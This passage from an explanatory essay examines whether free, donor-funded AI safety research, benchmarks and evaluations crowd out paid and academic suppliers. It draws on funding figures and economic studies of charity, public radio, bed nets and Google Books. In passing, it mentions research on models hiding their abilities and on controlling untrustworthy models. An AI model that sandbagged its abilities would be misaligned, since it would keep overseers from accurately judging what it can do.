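# Does free, donor-funded AI safety work crowd out commercial and academic alternatives?

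## What is given away, what is sold, and what crowding out means

AI safety work is the effort to find, measure and reduce the harms that advanced AI systems could cause. Much of it is free to use. Foundations, wealthy individuals and governments pay researchers to test models, write software and build benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models), and the researchers publish the results. Companies also sell AI assurance, which means testing, auditing, certifying or monitoring AI systems so that others can judge whether to trust them. Universities work on many of the same problems.

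Free work could hurt other suppliers by taking their customers, donors and staff. Economists call it crowding out when subsidized provision reduces the activity of other suppliers or funders. Free work could also help other suppliers by giving them methods they did not have to invent and buyers who have learned to ask for tests. The opposite effect, in which subsidized provision increases others' activity, is called crowding in.

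A donor has a stake in which effect is larger, because a million dollars that only replaces a million from someone else funds no additional work. The founder of a testing company wants to know whether a well-funded nonprofit will start giving away, within a year, what the company sells. A professor may feel both effects if an organization's free tools make a small lab's experiments affordable but the organization also hires the lab's best students.

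### Four kinds of free work

The answer may differ for published research, benchmarks, open-source tools, and assessments of a particular model, because they are different sorts of goods. One sort is the public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others, and which the supplier cannot easily withhold from people who don't pay.

Published research fits the definition well. A paper on how a model might hide its abilities remains just as useful however many people read it, and a company that paid for the work would struggle to charge readers for it. Markets tend to undersupply such goods, which is the standard argument for subsidizing them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes this argument for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, saying that companies often have little commercial reason to produce such data. (Coefficient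 Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest donor in the field.) If that is right, Epoch's free data has few paid alternatives to displace.

Benchmarks are public goods too. Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a test of hacking skill that any number of evaluators can run at once. But a public test loses its value as models approach the top score or train on its questions. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95%, the developers may be training on the benchmark. A builder can keep the questions secret, but that also makes it possible to charge for the benchmark. EquiStamp, a company that sells evaluations, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using unpublished software flaws.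 One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Giving that benchmark away would also give away the flaws, so it's hard to see how it could be free in the way Cybench is.

Open-source code costs nothing to copy, but installing, adapting and maintaining it takes labor. The same free package can therefore be a substitute that replaces one firm's product and a complement that makes another's cheaper to supply or more useful. For example, a firm that licenses testing software could lose sales to a free package that does the same job, while a firm that charges for running tests may adopt the package itself.

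Assessing a particular model is a service that takes scarce staff time. While the staff of a third-party evaluator (an organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models or practices) work on one model, they can't work on another. Model access is also scarce. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days before a release where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Developers grant this access voluntarily. Crowding out is therefore plausible here, because a subsidized evaluator may take a place that a paid one would otherwise get.

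The written report of an assessment, by contrast, is a public good once published, like any other paper, but publishing it is optional. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the US government's small testing center has stopped publishing its research. Taxpayers still fund the work, but outside firms and universities can no longer build on it.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, make a related distinction between developing an evaluation and conducting one. A test that works on any model needs to be built only once. But some tests depend on drawing out a specific model's abilities by trial and error, and developing those can require as much access to the model as running them. The distinction between a reusable benchmark and a one-off service is therefore least clear for some of the most demanding tests.

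### Who supplies what

Nonprofits and government institutes provide most of the donor- and taxpayer-funded work outside universities. Some of the nonprofits are no longer small. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before release, does its own research and has put more than £15 million into grants. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

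Start-ups get money from investors as well as customers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a hand-built dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, records about $268 million of venture capital in five start-ups. The largest sum, $108.5 million, went to Protect AI, which sells security products for AI systems.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Who pays | What users are charged |
|---|---|---|---|
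| Nonprofits (Redwood Research, Epoch AI, METR) | Research, data, benchmarks, tools, some model assessments | Mainly foundations and individual donors | Nothing for published work; terms for assessments vary |
| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute, US CAISSI) | Pre-release testing, research, technical standards; in the UK, grants to others | Taxpayers | Normally nothing |
| Start-ups (EquiStamp, Goodfire, Gray Swan, Protect AI) | Evaluations, monitoring and security software; some free research | Customers and investors | Contract or subscription fees |
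| Consultancies | Audits, governance advice, preparation for certification | Client companies | Project fees |
| Universities | Research, benchmarks, trained graduates | Government and foundation grants, university budgets | Nothing for published work |

Organizations move between these rows. Apollo Research, for instance, began as a grant-funded evaluator and has since become a company. The table omits the AI developers' own safety teams, which do much of the same work in-house, so every supplier listed competes with them to some degree.

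### How much money pays for it

Philanthropists gave roughly $0.5 billion to AI safety in 2025 and are on course to commit about $1.8 billion in 2026. Governments spent roughly $0.13 billion or more in 2025.

The philanthropic totals are sums of the rows in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of eleven funders. The 2025 total is $554 million, including an estimated $400 million from Coefficient Giving, based on its public grants. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, which would lower the total to $505 million. Some money appears twice because some funders give to others on the list.

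The 2026 figure is much less certain. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August alone. But about a third of the total comes from two guesses. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the bulletin doubles half a year's growth in its lifetime giving, from $89 million to $266 million. For the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the bulletin assumes that $250 million of a planned $1 billion across all causes will go to AI safety. Some commitments, such as the grants to Redwood and Epoch, will also be spent over several years, so the field will probably spend far less than $1.8 billion this year.

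A cross-check on the estimate of $0.5 billion for 2025 doesn't fit very well. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for 2024, but Coefficient Giving committed only $168 million that year to its technical, security and fieldbuilding work. Other donors, or its own grants for AI policy, would have had to supply at least $280 million more. The bulletin lists only $154 million from all other donors in 2025. The gap may be due to how much policy work is counted as safety, and it suggests that the estimate for 2025 is more likely too low than too high.

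The largest government item is the UK institute. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, put its budget at £66 million for 2025/26, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Congress allocated the American center $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current level at $11 million. The genealogy adds $140 million for programs in Canada, Australia and the EU and at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Assuming each of those sums covers four or five years, they come to about $30 million a year. The resulting total of $0.13 billion leaves out China and most other countries, classified work, and nearly all the general research money that universities spend on safety topics.

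Government budgets are rising too. The UK institute's planned budget was £60 million a year until 2029/30, but in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million. The American center's budget request for fiscal 2027 is $28 million.

On these numbers, philanthropy outspent government about four to one in 2025. The genealogy instead finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but that seems to be a result of what its dataset covers. Its government entries for all years sum to about $339 million, less than Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 alone.

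### Money, suppliers and effort

To say how much crowding out occurs, one has to compare two situations. Let *S* be the amount of work that a subsidy pays for. Let *Y*₁ be what everyone else does when the subsidy exists, and *Y*₀ what everyone else would have done without it. The effect on others is

*C* = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

and the total amount of work changes by *S* + *C*. A negative *C* is crowding out and a positive *C* is crowding in.

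Suppose a foundation pays for $10 million of model testing. Other suppliers would have done $8 million of testing without the grant, but do $5 million with it. Then *C* is −$3 million, the grant has added $7 million of testing, and the rate of crowding out is 30%. At a rate of 100%, the grant adds nothing. DSIT estimates an effect in the opposite direction for British public research spending, with each pound drawing in £2 of private research spending on average. That average covers all research, so it is weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

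The "activity" in the definition can be money, suppliers or effort. A subsidy displaces money when a second donor or a government sees that a project has funding and gives less. It displaces suppliers when a company loses customers, closes or never starts because of it. It displaces effort when it moves scarce people, computing power or model access from one organization to another.

A grant can add money to a field without adding work. For example, a nonprofit might use a grant to hire five evaluators from a start-up that cannot replace them. If no donor cuts back, the money is fully additional, but there are no more evaluators than before. This could happen in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for talent. How much of that money pays for new work depends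 on where the people come from and how fast the field can train more of them.

Crowding out is not always a loss. If a free tool replaces an equally good paid one, the seller is worse off, but the buyers keep their money and the seller's engineers can work on something else. Crowding out is most worrying when the free version is worse, or when it could disappear if a single donor changed their mind.

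### The missing comparison

Anyone can observe *Y*₁. Nobody can observe *Y*₀, and this is the main difficulty with the whole question.

Growth figures alone can't show whether subsidies crowd out other suppliers, because they don't show how much those suppliers would have grown without the subsidies. Donations have multiplied, governments have set up institutes, and investors have put hundreds of millions into start-ups. The genealogy counts 24 new organizations in 2024 alone. Suppose the activity of other suppliers grew from $20 million to $50 million a year while subsidies also grew. If it would have reached only $35 million without the subsidies, they crowded in $15 million, but if it would have reached $70 million, they crowded out $20 million. Rapid AI progress is an obvious common cause of growth in both, since it gives donors, investors and customers reason to spend more at the same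 time.

The opposite pattern, a lot of free work and few paid rivals, would prove just as little. Donors look for gaps that companies have left, as Coefficient Giving did with Epoch's data, so this pattern would appear even if the free work had displaced nobody.

People involved in the funding make claims about *Y*₀. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, is asked whether safety infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropy. He replies that "that specific infrastructure clearly would not exist". That is quite plausible for Redwood itself, but crowding out depends on whether a company, a university group or a government team would have done some of the same work in its place, which his answer leaves open. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that governments do not encourage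 outside evaluation developers when they build tests in-house, and that grants to third parties could. This is a sensible hypothesis, but they offer only reasoning for it, without measurements.

A better test would compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. This is difficult to do with the field's largest funder, which finds most of its grantees through its own research and so leaves no clear group of near-misses. Researchers could also study what happens when funding suddenly stops. The FTX Future Fund had paid out at least $18.7 million for AI safety in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November, for reasons unrelated to AI. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month and interest in the field rose sharply, which makes the effect of the lost funding hard to isolate.

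No study appears to have directly measured crowding out in AI safety, whether of money, suppliers or effort. Economists have measured it in other fields, and have done so longest in charitable giving.

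## Whether grants displace other donors and governments

Economists usually start by assuming a donor who cares about a result, such as how much safety research gets done, but not about who pays for it. When someone else pays for part of it, the donor has less reason to give. Under some conditions, the donor cuts their giving by exactly the amount the other party paid, so total funding doesn't rise.

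### Why displacement can be complete

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved the result that most later work builds on. Suppose several people each pay for part of the same public good, and $10 of income moves from one of them to another. The person who lost the $10 gives $10 less to the public good, and the person who gained it gives $10 more. Total giving and each person's private spending stay the same, even if the two people have very different tastes.

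The proof is short. At given prices, each contributor's preferred private spending, *c*, depends only on the total amount of the public good, *G*. Everyone spends all their income on one or the other, so adding up the budgets gives

*Y* = *G* + *c*₁(*G*) + *c*₂(*G*) + …

where *Y* is everyone's combined income. No individual's income appears in the equation, so moving income around among contributors can't change *G*.

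A tax can have the same effect. *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) describes a government that taxes donors and spends the proceeds on the cause they already support. A donor who pays $50 in tax can cut her gift by $50. This leaves her private spending and the cause's total funding exactly as she chose before the tax, so she has no reason to do anything else.

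Dollar-for-dollar crowd-out needs strong assumptions. Donors must know about the government's contribution, think of it as paying for the same thing as their gifts, and care only about the total. Everyone who pays the tax that funds it must also be giving at least as much as the tax takes. A person who gives $20 and pays $50 in tax can cut their giving by only $20, and a person who gives nothing can't cut anything. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian worked out this limit in 1986. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews the literature that followed.

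Very few British taxpayers donate to AI safety, so nearly all of the UK AI Security Institute's budget comes from people who have no donations to cut. The tax argument therefore gives little reason to expect the institute to displace private donations completely, although donors might still respond to it as they would to any other outside funder.

### A grant from outside

A foundation doesn't take its grant money from other donors. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) account for this in *Why Do People Give?* by adding together the donor's own money and what others give, a total they call her "social income".

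If a donor has $1,000 and wants 10% of her social income to go to the cause, she gives $100 when there is no other funder. If a foundation then gives $50, her social income is $1,050 and she wants the cause to have $105, so she gives only $55. The foundation's $50 has raised the total by $5, which is a crowding-out rate of 90%. More generally, a donor who wants a fraction *a* of her social income to go to the cause cuts her gift by 1 − *a* dollars for each outside dollar, until she gives nothing. Here, she stops giving once the outside grant reaches about $111.

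A very large funder can lead small donors to stop giving altogether. Suppose a second donor with the same preferences has $10,000 and gives $1,000. The smaller donor's social income is now $2,000, so she wants the cause to have $200, but it already has $1,000. She gives nothing, and she would need more than $9,000 of her own to give anything. Faias and colleagues report that, by this logic, only the richest people in a large population contribute.

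Charities receive many small gifts alongside large ones. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, explains this by a "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself. A foundation can pay for the research a donor wanted to support, but the donor gets no warm glow from the foundation's gift.

The size of the difference depends on how much donors care about their own gift. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that weights the logarithms of private spending, the cause's total funding and the donor's own gift. Weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 reproduce the example above. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the donor still gives $100 when she is the only funder, but a $50 outside grant reduces her gift only to about $83.

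| Other money for the cause | Donor's money after tax | Donor's gift | Cause's total | Crowding-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $100 | $100 | – |
| $50 from a tax on the donor | $950 | $50 | $100 | 100% |
| $150 from a tax on the donor | $850 | $0 | $150 | 67% |
| $50 from outside | $1,000 | $55 | $105 | 90% |
| $50 from outside, donor has a warm glow | $1,000 | $83 | $133 | 35% |

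Each outside dollar also displaces less as others give more. With the warm glow, an outside grant of $500 would cut the gift to about $58, so it displaces only about two and a half times as much as a $50 grant would. Intuitively, once others have paid for most of the work, anyone still giving does so largely for the sake of giving.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment that paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. Only the participant and the researchers could pay for books for the child. When the researchers moved money from the participant's budget to their own contribution, the participant's gift fell by 97% of the amount moved if the researchers were giving little, and by 82% if they were giving more. Participants did value the warm glow of giving, but on average they gave it less than one-twentieth of the weight they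 gave to the child getting books.

### What happens when charities receive grants

Outside the laboratory, donations to a charity can fall after a grant because donors give less or because the charity does less fundraising. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated these effects using data on more than 8,000 American charities. They found that government grants reduced donations by about 75% of the grants' value, mostly because the charities did less fundraising.

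NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary of an earlier draft, reports that for every $1,000 in grants, a charity spent $141 less on fundraising and lost an estimated $757 in donations as a result. In direct response to the grants, donors gave $41 more. Including the $141 saved on fundraising, the charity by these figures had about $425 more to spend on its work.

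Donors' own reactions ranged from causing 30% of the crowding out to a slight increase in giving, depending on which charities Andreoni and Payne included. Their later study, *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, used more detailed records from over 6,000 charities. Individuals hardly changed their giving when a charity received a government grant, but other charities gave it less. This matters for AI safety because much of the field's money comes from professional grantmakers who can read an applicant's accounts.

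Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied applicants to a British lottery fund. Their study comes close to comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost, a comparison that AI safety lacks. When charities scored the same on the formal criteria, officials probably chose between them on grounds unrelated to quality, so the winners were close to a random selection. Overall, the grants did not displace other income, and smaller charities that won survived longer and raised more from other sources. According to the working paper by Andreoni and colleagues, the benefits could last for several years and may have been larger when the grant was seed funding.

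It's not clear why the American and British results differ so much. One plausible reason is that a small charity with few donors does little fundraising, so it has little to cut when it receives a grant. The grant may also pay for the staff who write its next application.

### Why experiments and field data disagree

The same disagreement appears across the literature. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined earlier studies and found that an extra $1 of government support was associated with a $0.64 fall in donations in experiments, but a $0.06 rise in other data. About two-thirds of the estimates were negative. A second review, *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, pooled 637 estimates from 60 studies and found almost no relationship between government grants and donations.

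Part of the gap comes from what donors know. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues describe a typical experiment in which one version gives the participant $18 and the recipient $2, and another gives the participant $15 and the recipient $5. Participants can see that the recipient has $3 more in the second version. They reduced their giving by about 74% of that difference. In another experiment, displacement was either zero or complete, depending on how the researchers described the tax.

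Ordinary donors rarely have such clear information. *Heterogeneity in crowding out* compared Dutch donations from 2002 to 2014 with press reports about public funding, and found that the reports often didn't match the actual changes in funding. Government support still displaced donations for social services, health and nature, though not for every cause.

As de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, experiments also have few other donors, which makes displacement stronger. Experiments also leave out some of the ways a grant can attract money. A grant may signal to others that a little-known group is trustworthy, and there is some evidence that this effect is stronger for younger charities.

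But the field data may understate displacement. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* notes that a charity's reputation can attract both government money and donations. The two would then rise together even if each grant displaced some giving. Studies designed to deal with this problem still produce estimates ranging from Andreoni and Payne's 75% to the British study's zero. De Wit and colleagues conclude that estimating "the" crowding-out effect is not very useful, because it varies so much with the setting.

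### One large funder in a small field

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. If small donors leave a cause to its largest funder, that should happen in this field.

AI safety donors also resemble the participants in an experiment in that there are few of them and many know a lot about what the others fund. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field's beginnings to a small group of private donors and describe a culture in which people prefer to settle ethical questions by calculation. A donor who calculates how much difference a gift makes will ask whether Coefficient Giving would have paid anyway. I therefore expect more displacement here than the average field study finds.

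Other donors' gifts can also displace Coefficient Giving's grants. Suppose a research group needs $2 million and Coefficient Giving is willing to cover all of it. If a smaller donor gives the group $500,000, Coefficient Giving can pay $1.5 million and spend the other $500,000 elsewhere. The smaller donor has in effect funded whatever Coefficient Giving supports next, which that donor might not have chosen. Faias and colleagues describe a general version of this, in which a change in one cause affects another because the same donor supports both.

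A limit on how much a group will accept from one funder can reverse the effect. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group will take at most a share *s* of its budget from Coefficient Giving, and others give it *O*, then the most that Coefficient Giving can contribute is

*s* / (1 − *s*) × *O*

If Coefficient Giving caps its share of a grantee's funding at one half, it can give another dollar for each extra dollar from someone else, or 50 cents if the cap is one third. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match of about a dollar for a dollar. It has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

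The match works only if the group is already at its cap, can use more money, and has a main funder who wants to give more. Even then, the field may gain less than the group does. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent the matching dollar on a different safety project, the only new money is the outside donor's. Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to other donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last grants its main funding partner, Good Ventures, makes in AI safety. If so, moving the money would be worthwhile, but the estimate comes from an appeal for donors, which gives no data on how often caps limit funding.

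Caps also stop a group from giving up on fundraising. Andreoni and Payne suggest a similar rule for government grants, which would require charities to match part of each grant with new donations. Without such a rule, a nonprofit with several years of funding from one source has little reason to spend its director's time on smaller donors.

A cap also magnifies losses. A group with a cap of one half might receive $3 million from Coefficient Giving and $3 million from others. If the others withdraw $1 million, Coefficient Giving has to cut its contribution to $2 million as well, and the budget falls from $6 million to $4 million. Such withdrawals are plausible when a group looks rich. IZA World of Labor describes research on a 1986 American tax reform which suggests that donors cut back more when they think a charity has plenty of other income. A donor with $5,000 might well think this about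 Redwood Research after reading about its grant from Coefficient Giving.

Displacement is limited, though, because not all money is interchangeable. Coefficient Giving argues that European policy groups benefit from having European funders, and right-of-center groups from having right-of-center ones. Good Ventures also declines to fund some promising work, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. The largest funder can't displace other donors from projects it won't support, unless those donors wrongly assume it is already funding them.

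### New donors and government budgets

Other donors have kept giving as Coefficient Giving has grown. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, was independently funding technical research before Coefficient Giving expanded its grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to see the growing value of that work and was glad the smaller fund existed. But it also advises more than 20 individual donors, so some of the newer funding is based on its recommendations and isn't a fully independent check on its judgment.

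The 2026 totals also support this. The funder bulletin's figures imply roughly $370 million from donors other than Coefficient Giving, up from $154 million in 2025. This estimate includes only the growth Longview Philanthropy has already reported and nothing from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's share is still a little over 70%, but it falls to about 55% if the bulletin's guesses about Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are right.

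This growth is hard to reconcile with the simple model in which only the largest donor gives, but it doesn't by itself rule out partial displacement.

Governments can also leave a cause to philanthropists. De Wit and colleagues cite studies of American higher education in which private donations displaced public subsidies, apparently because politicians could then spend the money on something more popular. Something similar could happen to the American testing center, but there is no direct evidence that donations have kept its budget small.

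In Britain, public funding has grown alongside philanthropy. The AI Security Institute also works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, a line of research that Redwood pioneered with Coefficient Giving's support. The institute might have started this work without Redwood's example, but Redwood's funding didn't deter it.

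## How a free service takes customers from a paid one

Free work can hurt companies even if it doesn't reduce anyone's donations. A company that sells tests has to spend money building them and paying its staff before it has any customers. If potential customers can get a good enough test for free, the company may never earn that money back.

### One paid firm and one free rival

Suppose there are *N* potential buyers, and each values a service of quality *q* at θ*q* a year, where θ measures how much that buyer cares about quality. Values of θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. One firm could sell a service of quality *p*, with a fixed cost of *F* a year and no extra cost per customer. A subsidized supplier gives away a service of lower quality, *f*.

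A buyer pays the firm's price, *r*, only if the extra quality is worth at least that much, which means θ(*p* − *f*) ≥ *r*. The firm's revenue is therefore

*Nr*(1 − *r* / (*p* − *f*))

which is highest when *r* = (*p* − *f*) / 2. At that price half the buyers pay, and the firm earns

*N*(*p* − *f*) / 4

It enters the market only if this covers *F*.

For example, let *N* be 100, *p* be 10 and *F* be 150, with all money in thousands of dollars. Without a free rival, the firm charges 5, sells to 50 buyers and earns 250, so it enters. If someone gives away a service of quality 6, the firm's best price falls to 2 and its revenue to 100, so it stays out.

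Half the buyers would pay in both cases, so the free rival hurts this firm by forcing down its price. The exact result depends on the even spread of θ, and a real firm would probably lose some customers too. Still, a steady number of customers is poor evidence that a free service hasn't harmed a firm.

The effect of the free service also depends on the size of the market. The firm needs 60 buyers to cover its costs if it has no free rival, but 150 if it competes with a free service of quality 6. The free service therefore keeps the firm out only when the market has between 60 and 150 buyers. No firm would have entered a smaller market anyway, and in a larger one the firm can survive alongside the free service.

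### When losing the firm is not a loss

If only the paid firm exists, its 50 customers get a service worth 375 to them in total. Subtracting the fixed cost of 150 leaves a surplus of 225. The firm's profit is 100 of this, and the customers' gain is the other 125. The other 50 buyers get nothing. If only the free service exists, all 100 buyers use it, and it is worth 300 to them in total. The free service is therefore better overall if it costs less than 75 to run.

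| Quality of free service | Firm's best price | Firm's revenue | Does the firm enter? | Total surplus before the free service's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free service | 5 | 250 | Yes | 225 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | Yes | 250 |
| 4 | 3 | 150 | Yes, but only breaks even | 275 |
| 4.4 | 2.8 | 140 | No | 220 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | No | 300 |
| 8 | 1 | 50 | No | 400 |

A free service does the most harm when it's barely good enough to keep the firm out. At a quality of 4, demanding buyers still pay for the better service and everyone else uses the free one. At 4.4, the firm is out of the market and even the demanding buyers have to use the free service. Total surplus is then lower than it would be without the free service, even if that service costs nothing to run.

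In that case, a donor could do a lot of good by helping the firm instead. The firm is only 10 short of covering its costs, so a grant of 10 would bring it into the market. The total surplus would rise from 220 to 280, because the firm's customers value the extra quality at more than they pay for it.

The model leaves out some reasons to worry about losing the firm, including the loss of innovation. If the firm could raise its quality from 10 to 12, it would break even against a free service of quality 6, but a firm that never starts has no profits to spend on improvements. Free suppliers also innovate, and their donors may be more patient than investors.

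The free supplier might also lose its funding. Suppose the free service of quality 6 costs 60 a year, so that the yearly surplus is 240, which is 15 more than with only the paid firm. If the donor withdraws and a paid firm takes a year to start up, the 225 of surplus lost that year cancels 15 years of gains. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly worry that government testing institutes could lose resources when public spending falls. They argue that a range of independently funded evaluators would stop an institute from becoming a "single point of failure".

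The model also leaves out some ways for a firm to survive. The firm could specialize, for instance by testing only medical software. If this halved its pool of potential buyers, its service would have to be worth up to 18 to those who remained for it to break even against a free service of quality 6. The firm could also survive if the free supplier had too few staff to serve everyone. If the free supplier could take only 40 of the 100 buyers, chosen at random, the firm could offer its service to the other 60 at the full price of 5 and earn the 150 it needs. A free service can run out of capacity in this way, but free downloadable software can't.

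### Public radio and the size of the market

US public radio shows the importance of market size. Commercial stations are also free to listeners, but advertisers pay to reach those listeners. A public station can therefore reduce a commercial station's income by drawing away its listeners.

In *Public Radio in the United States* (1997, final version 1999), Berry and Waldfogel examined whether commercial stations would have offered similar programs if public ones hadn't existed. According to NBER's 1998 summary, *Does Public Radio Compete with Commercial Radio?*, they collected data on stations, programs and listening in 165 markets. Public classical stations crowded out commercial ones in the larger markets. The effect was weaker for jazz, and public and commercial news didn't seem to be substitutes.

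The difference may arise because two classical stations can play the same recordings, while two newsrooms rarely produce the same program. In the model's terms, a public classical station is close in quality to its commercial rival, and a public news station offers something commercial news doesn't.

Most public radio subsidies went to stations with no commercial competitor in their format. Berry and Waldfogel estimated that roughly a quarter supported direct competition with existing commercial stations. For jazz and classical music, they estimated that a third of the funding went to markets where commercial stations would have offered similar programs without public radio.

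They didn't conclude that this third was wasted, because they would also have needed to know how similar the programs were and how much listeners valued them. Their earlier work suggests that losing some commercial stations could be good. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, Berry and Waldfogel (1996) estimated that unrestricted entry created losses equal to 40% of the industry's revenue, compared with the best number of stations. That estimate leaves out the benefit to listeners. If an extra hour of listening was worth more than about three times the 4.5 cents that advertisers paid for it, there weren't too many stations.

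The National Endowment for the Arts counted 40 commercial classical stations in 1998 and 28 in 2005. This decline is consistent with crowding out, but it could have many causes.

### Free samples and permanent free supply

Free offers might also do lasting damage by teaching people to expect a product for nothing. *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) tested this in Kenya with a new type of insecticide-treated bed net that was more comfortable and lasted longer than the nets in local shops.

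Dupas gave 1,120 households vouchers for the net at randomly chosen prices from zero to $3.80. Almost everyone offered a free net took it, but only 7% of those offered the highest price bought one. A year later, Dupas offered every household in four of the six study areas another net for $2.30.

About 14% of other households bought the second net, and having paid $0.75 or less for the first raised this by about 7 percentage points, though the difference was only marginally significant. It is still notable that these households didn't buy less, because most of them already had a net at home and were buying a spare. Dupas used a statistical model to separate the possible causes, and found that people had learned the net was good and showed no sign of treating the first price as the normal one.

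This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give away a trial version, but it is weaker evidence about free services that never end. Dupas' households had to pay $2.30 or go without a second net, whereas a company with a permanent free rival has to persuade people to pay when they could still have the free version. The experiment also had no established seller to displace. When 23 local shops were offered the new net, they wouldn't pay more than $1.50 wholesale because they doubted customers would buy it.

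Tanzania has had free bed nets for much longer. Treated nets for pregnant women and infants were available throughout the country from 2005 to 2014, partly through a voucher scheme. Donors stopped supporting the scheme in 2014, and free nets became the norm at clinics, alongside distribution in schools and mass campaigns.

Legitimate treated nets have since almost disappeared from shops. For *Persistence of Untreated Bed Nets in the Retail Market in Tanzania* (2025), Kamala, Loll and colleagues visited 1,469 sellers in 2024 and recorded 2,216 products. Only one was a legitimate treated net. Another 32 were treated nets that had leaked from free distribution programs, and the rest were untreated. Most wholesalers and retailers interviewed for an earlier survey, *Trends in retail sales of insecticide-treated nets and untreated nets in Tanzania* (Kamala, Mwingizi and colleagues, 2023), said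 the government's free nets had reduced their market share.

Sellers still had a business, but in untreated nets. A regular untreated net typically cost $3.43, compared with $1.91 for a leaked treated one. Sellers said that customers liked the choice of colors, shapes and sizes, and that most didn't ask whether a net was treated. The free nets lacked these features, which do less than treatment to prevent malaria.

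Free distribution may not be the main reason treated nets disappeared from shops. Taxes favored untreated nets, and the government was slow to approve treated ones. The surveys also have no comparison group of similar places without free nets. But if free nets did drive out the paid ones, they still didn't reach everyone. In 2022 only 53% of people had access to a treated net, against the government's target of 80%.

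### Google Books and products that people don't know about

A free version can increase paid sales if it helps people find something they would otherwise have missed. In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) studied this using Google's scans of old books from Harvard's main library. Google put the full text online, free and searchable. All the books were out of copyright, so any publisher could print a new edition.

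Google scanned the books from 2005 to 2009 in an order that depended mostly on convenience, so Nagaraj and Reimers could compare sales of scanned books with sales of books scanned later or not at all. Their main sales data covered 9,204 titles.

They estimated that scanning raised a book's sales by 4.8%, and its chance of selling at least one copy in a year by 7.7 percentage points. The gain came from less popular books, with no significant benefit for well-known ones. Other books by the same authors also sold more, even if Google hadn't scanned them. About half the overall gain came from new printed editions, mostly from small independent publishers with fewer resources for finding forgotten books.

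The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. An earlier draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (2019), estimated that sales rose by about 35%. One of the alternative methods in the published version gives a similar but much less precise figure. The estimates differ so much partly because most of these books sell no copies in a typical year, which makes percentage changes hard to measure.

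The same free copies reduced borrowing within Harvard. A book had about a 19% chance of being borrowed in a given year before scanning, compared with 11% afterwards. Harvard's readers already had a catalog and librarians to help them find books, so the free copies led them to few new ones but saved them a trip to the library.

Nagaraj and Reimers conclude that a free version promotes paid sales only if it is an imperfect substitute and leads people to things they didn't know about. Most studies of music and film piracy find that it reduces sales. This fits Nagaraj and Reimers's explanation, since a copied song does almost everything a purchased one does and many people who download it already know what they want.

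These conditions have a simple form in the entry model. If a free service increases the number of buyers from *N* to *N*′, the paid firm's revenue rises only if

*N*′ / *N* > *p* / (*p* − *f*)

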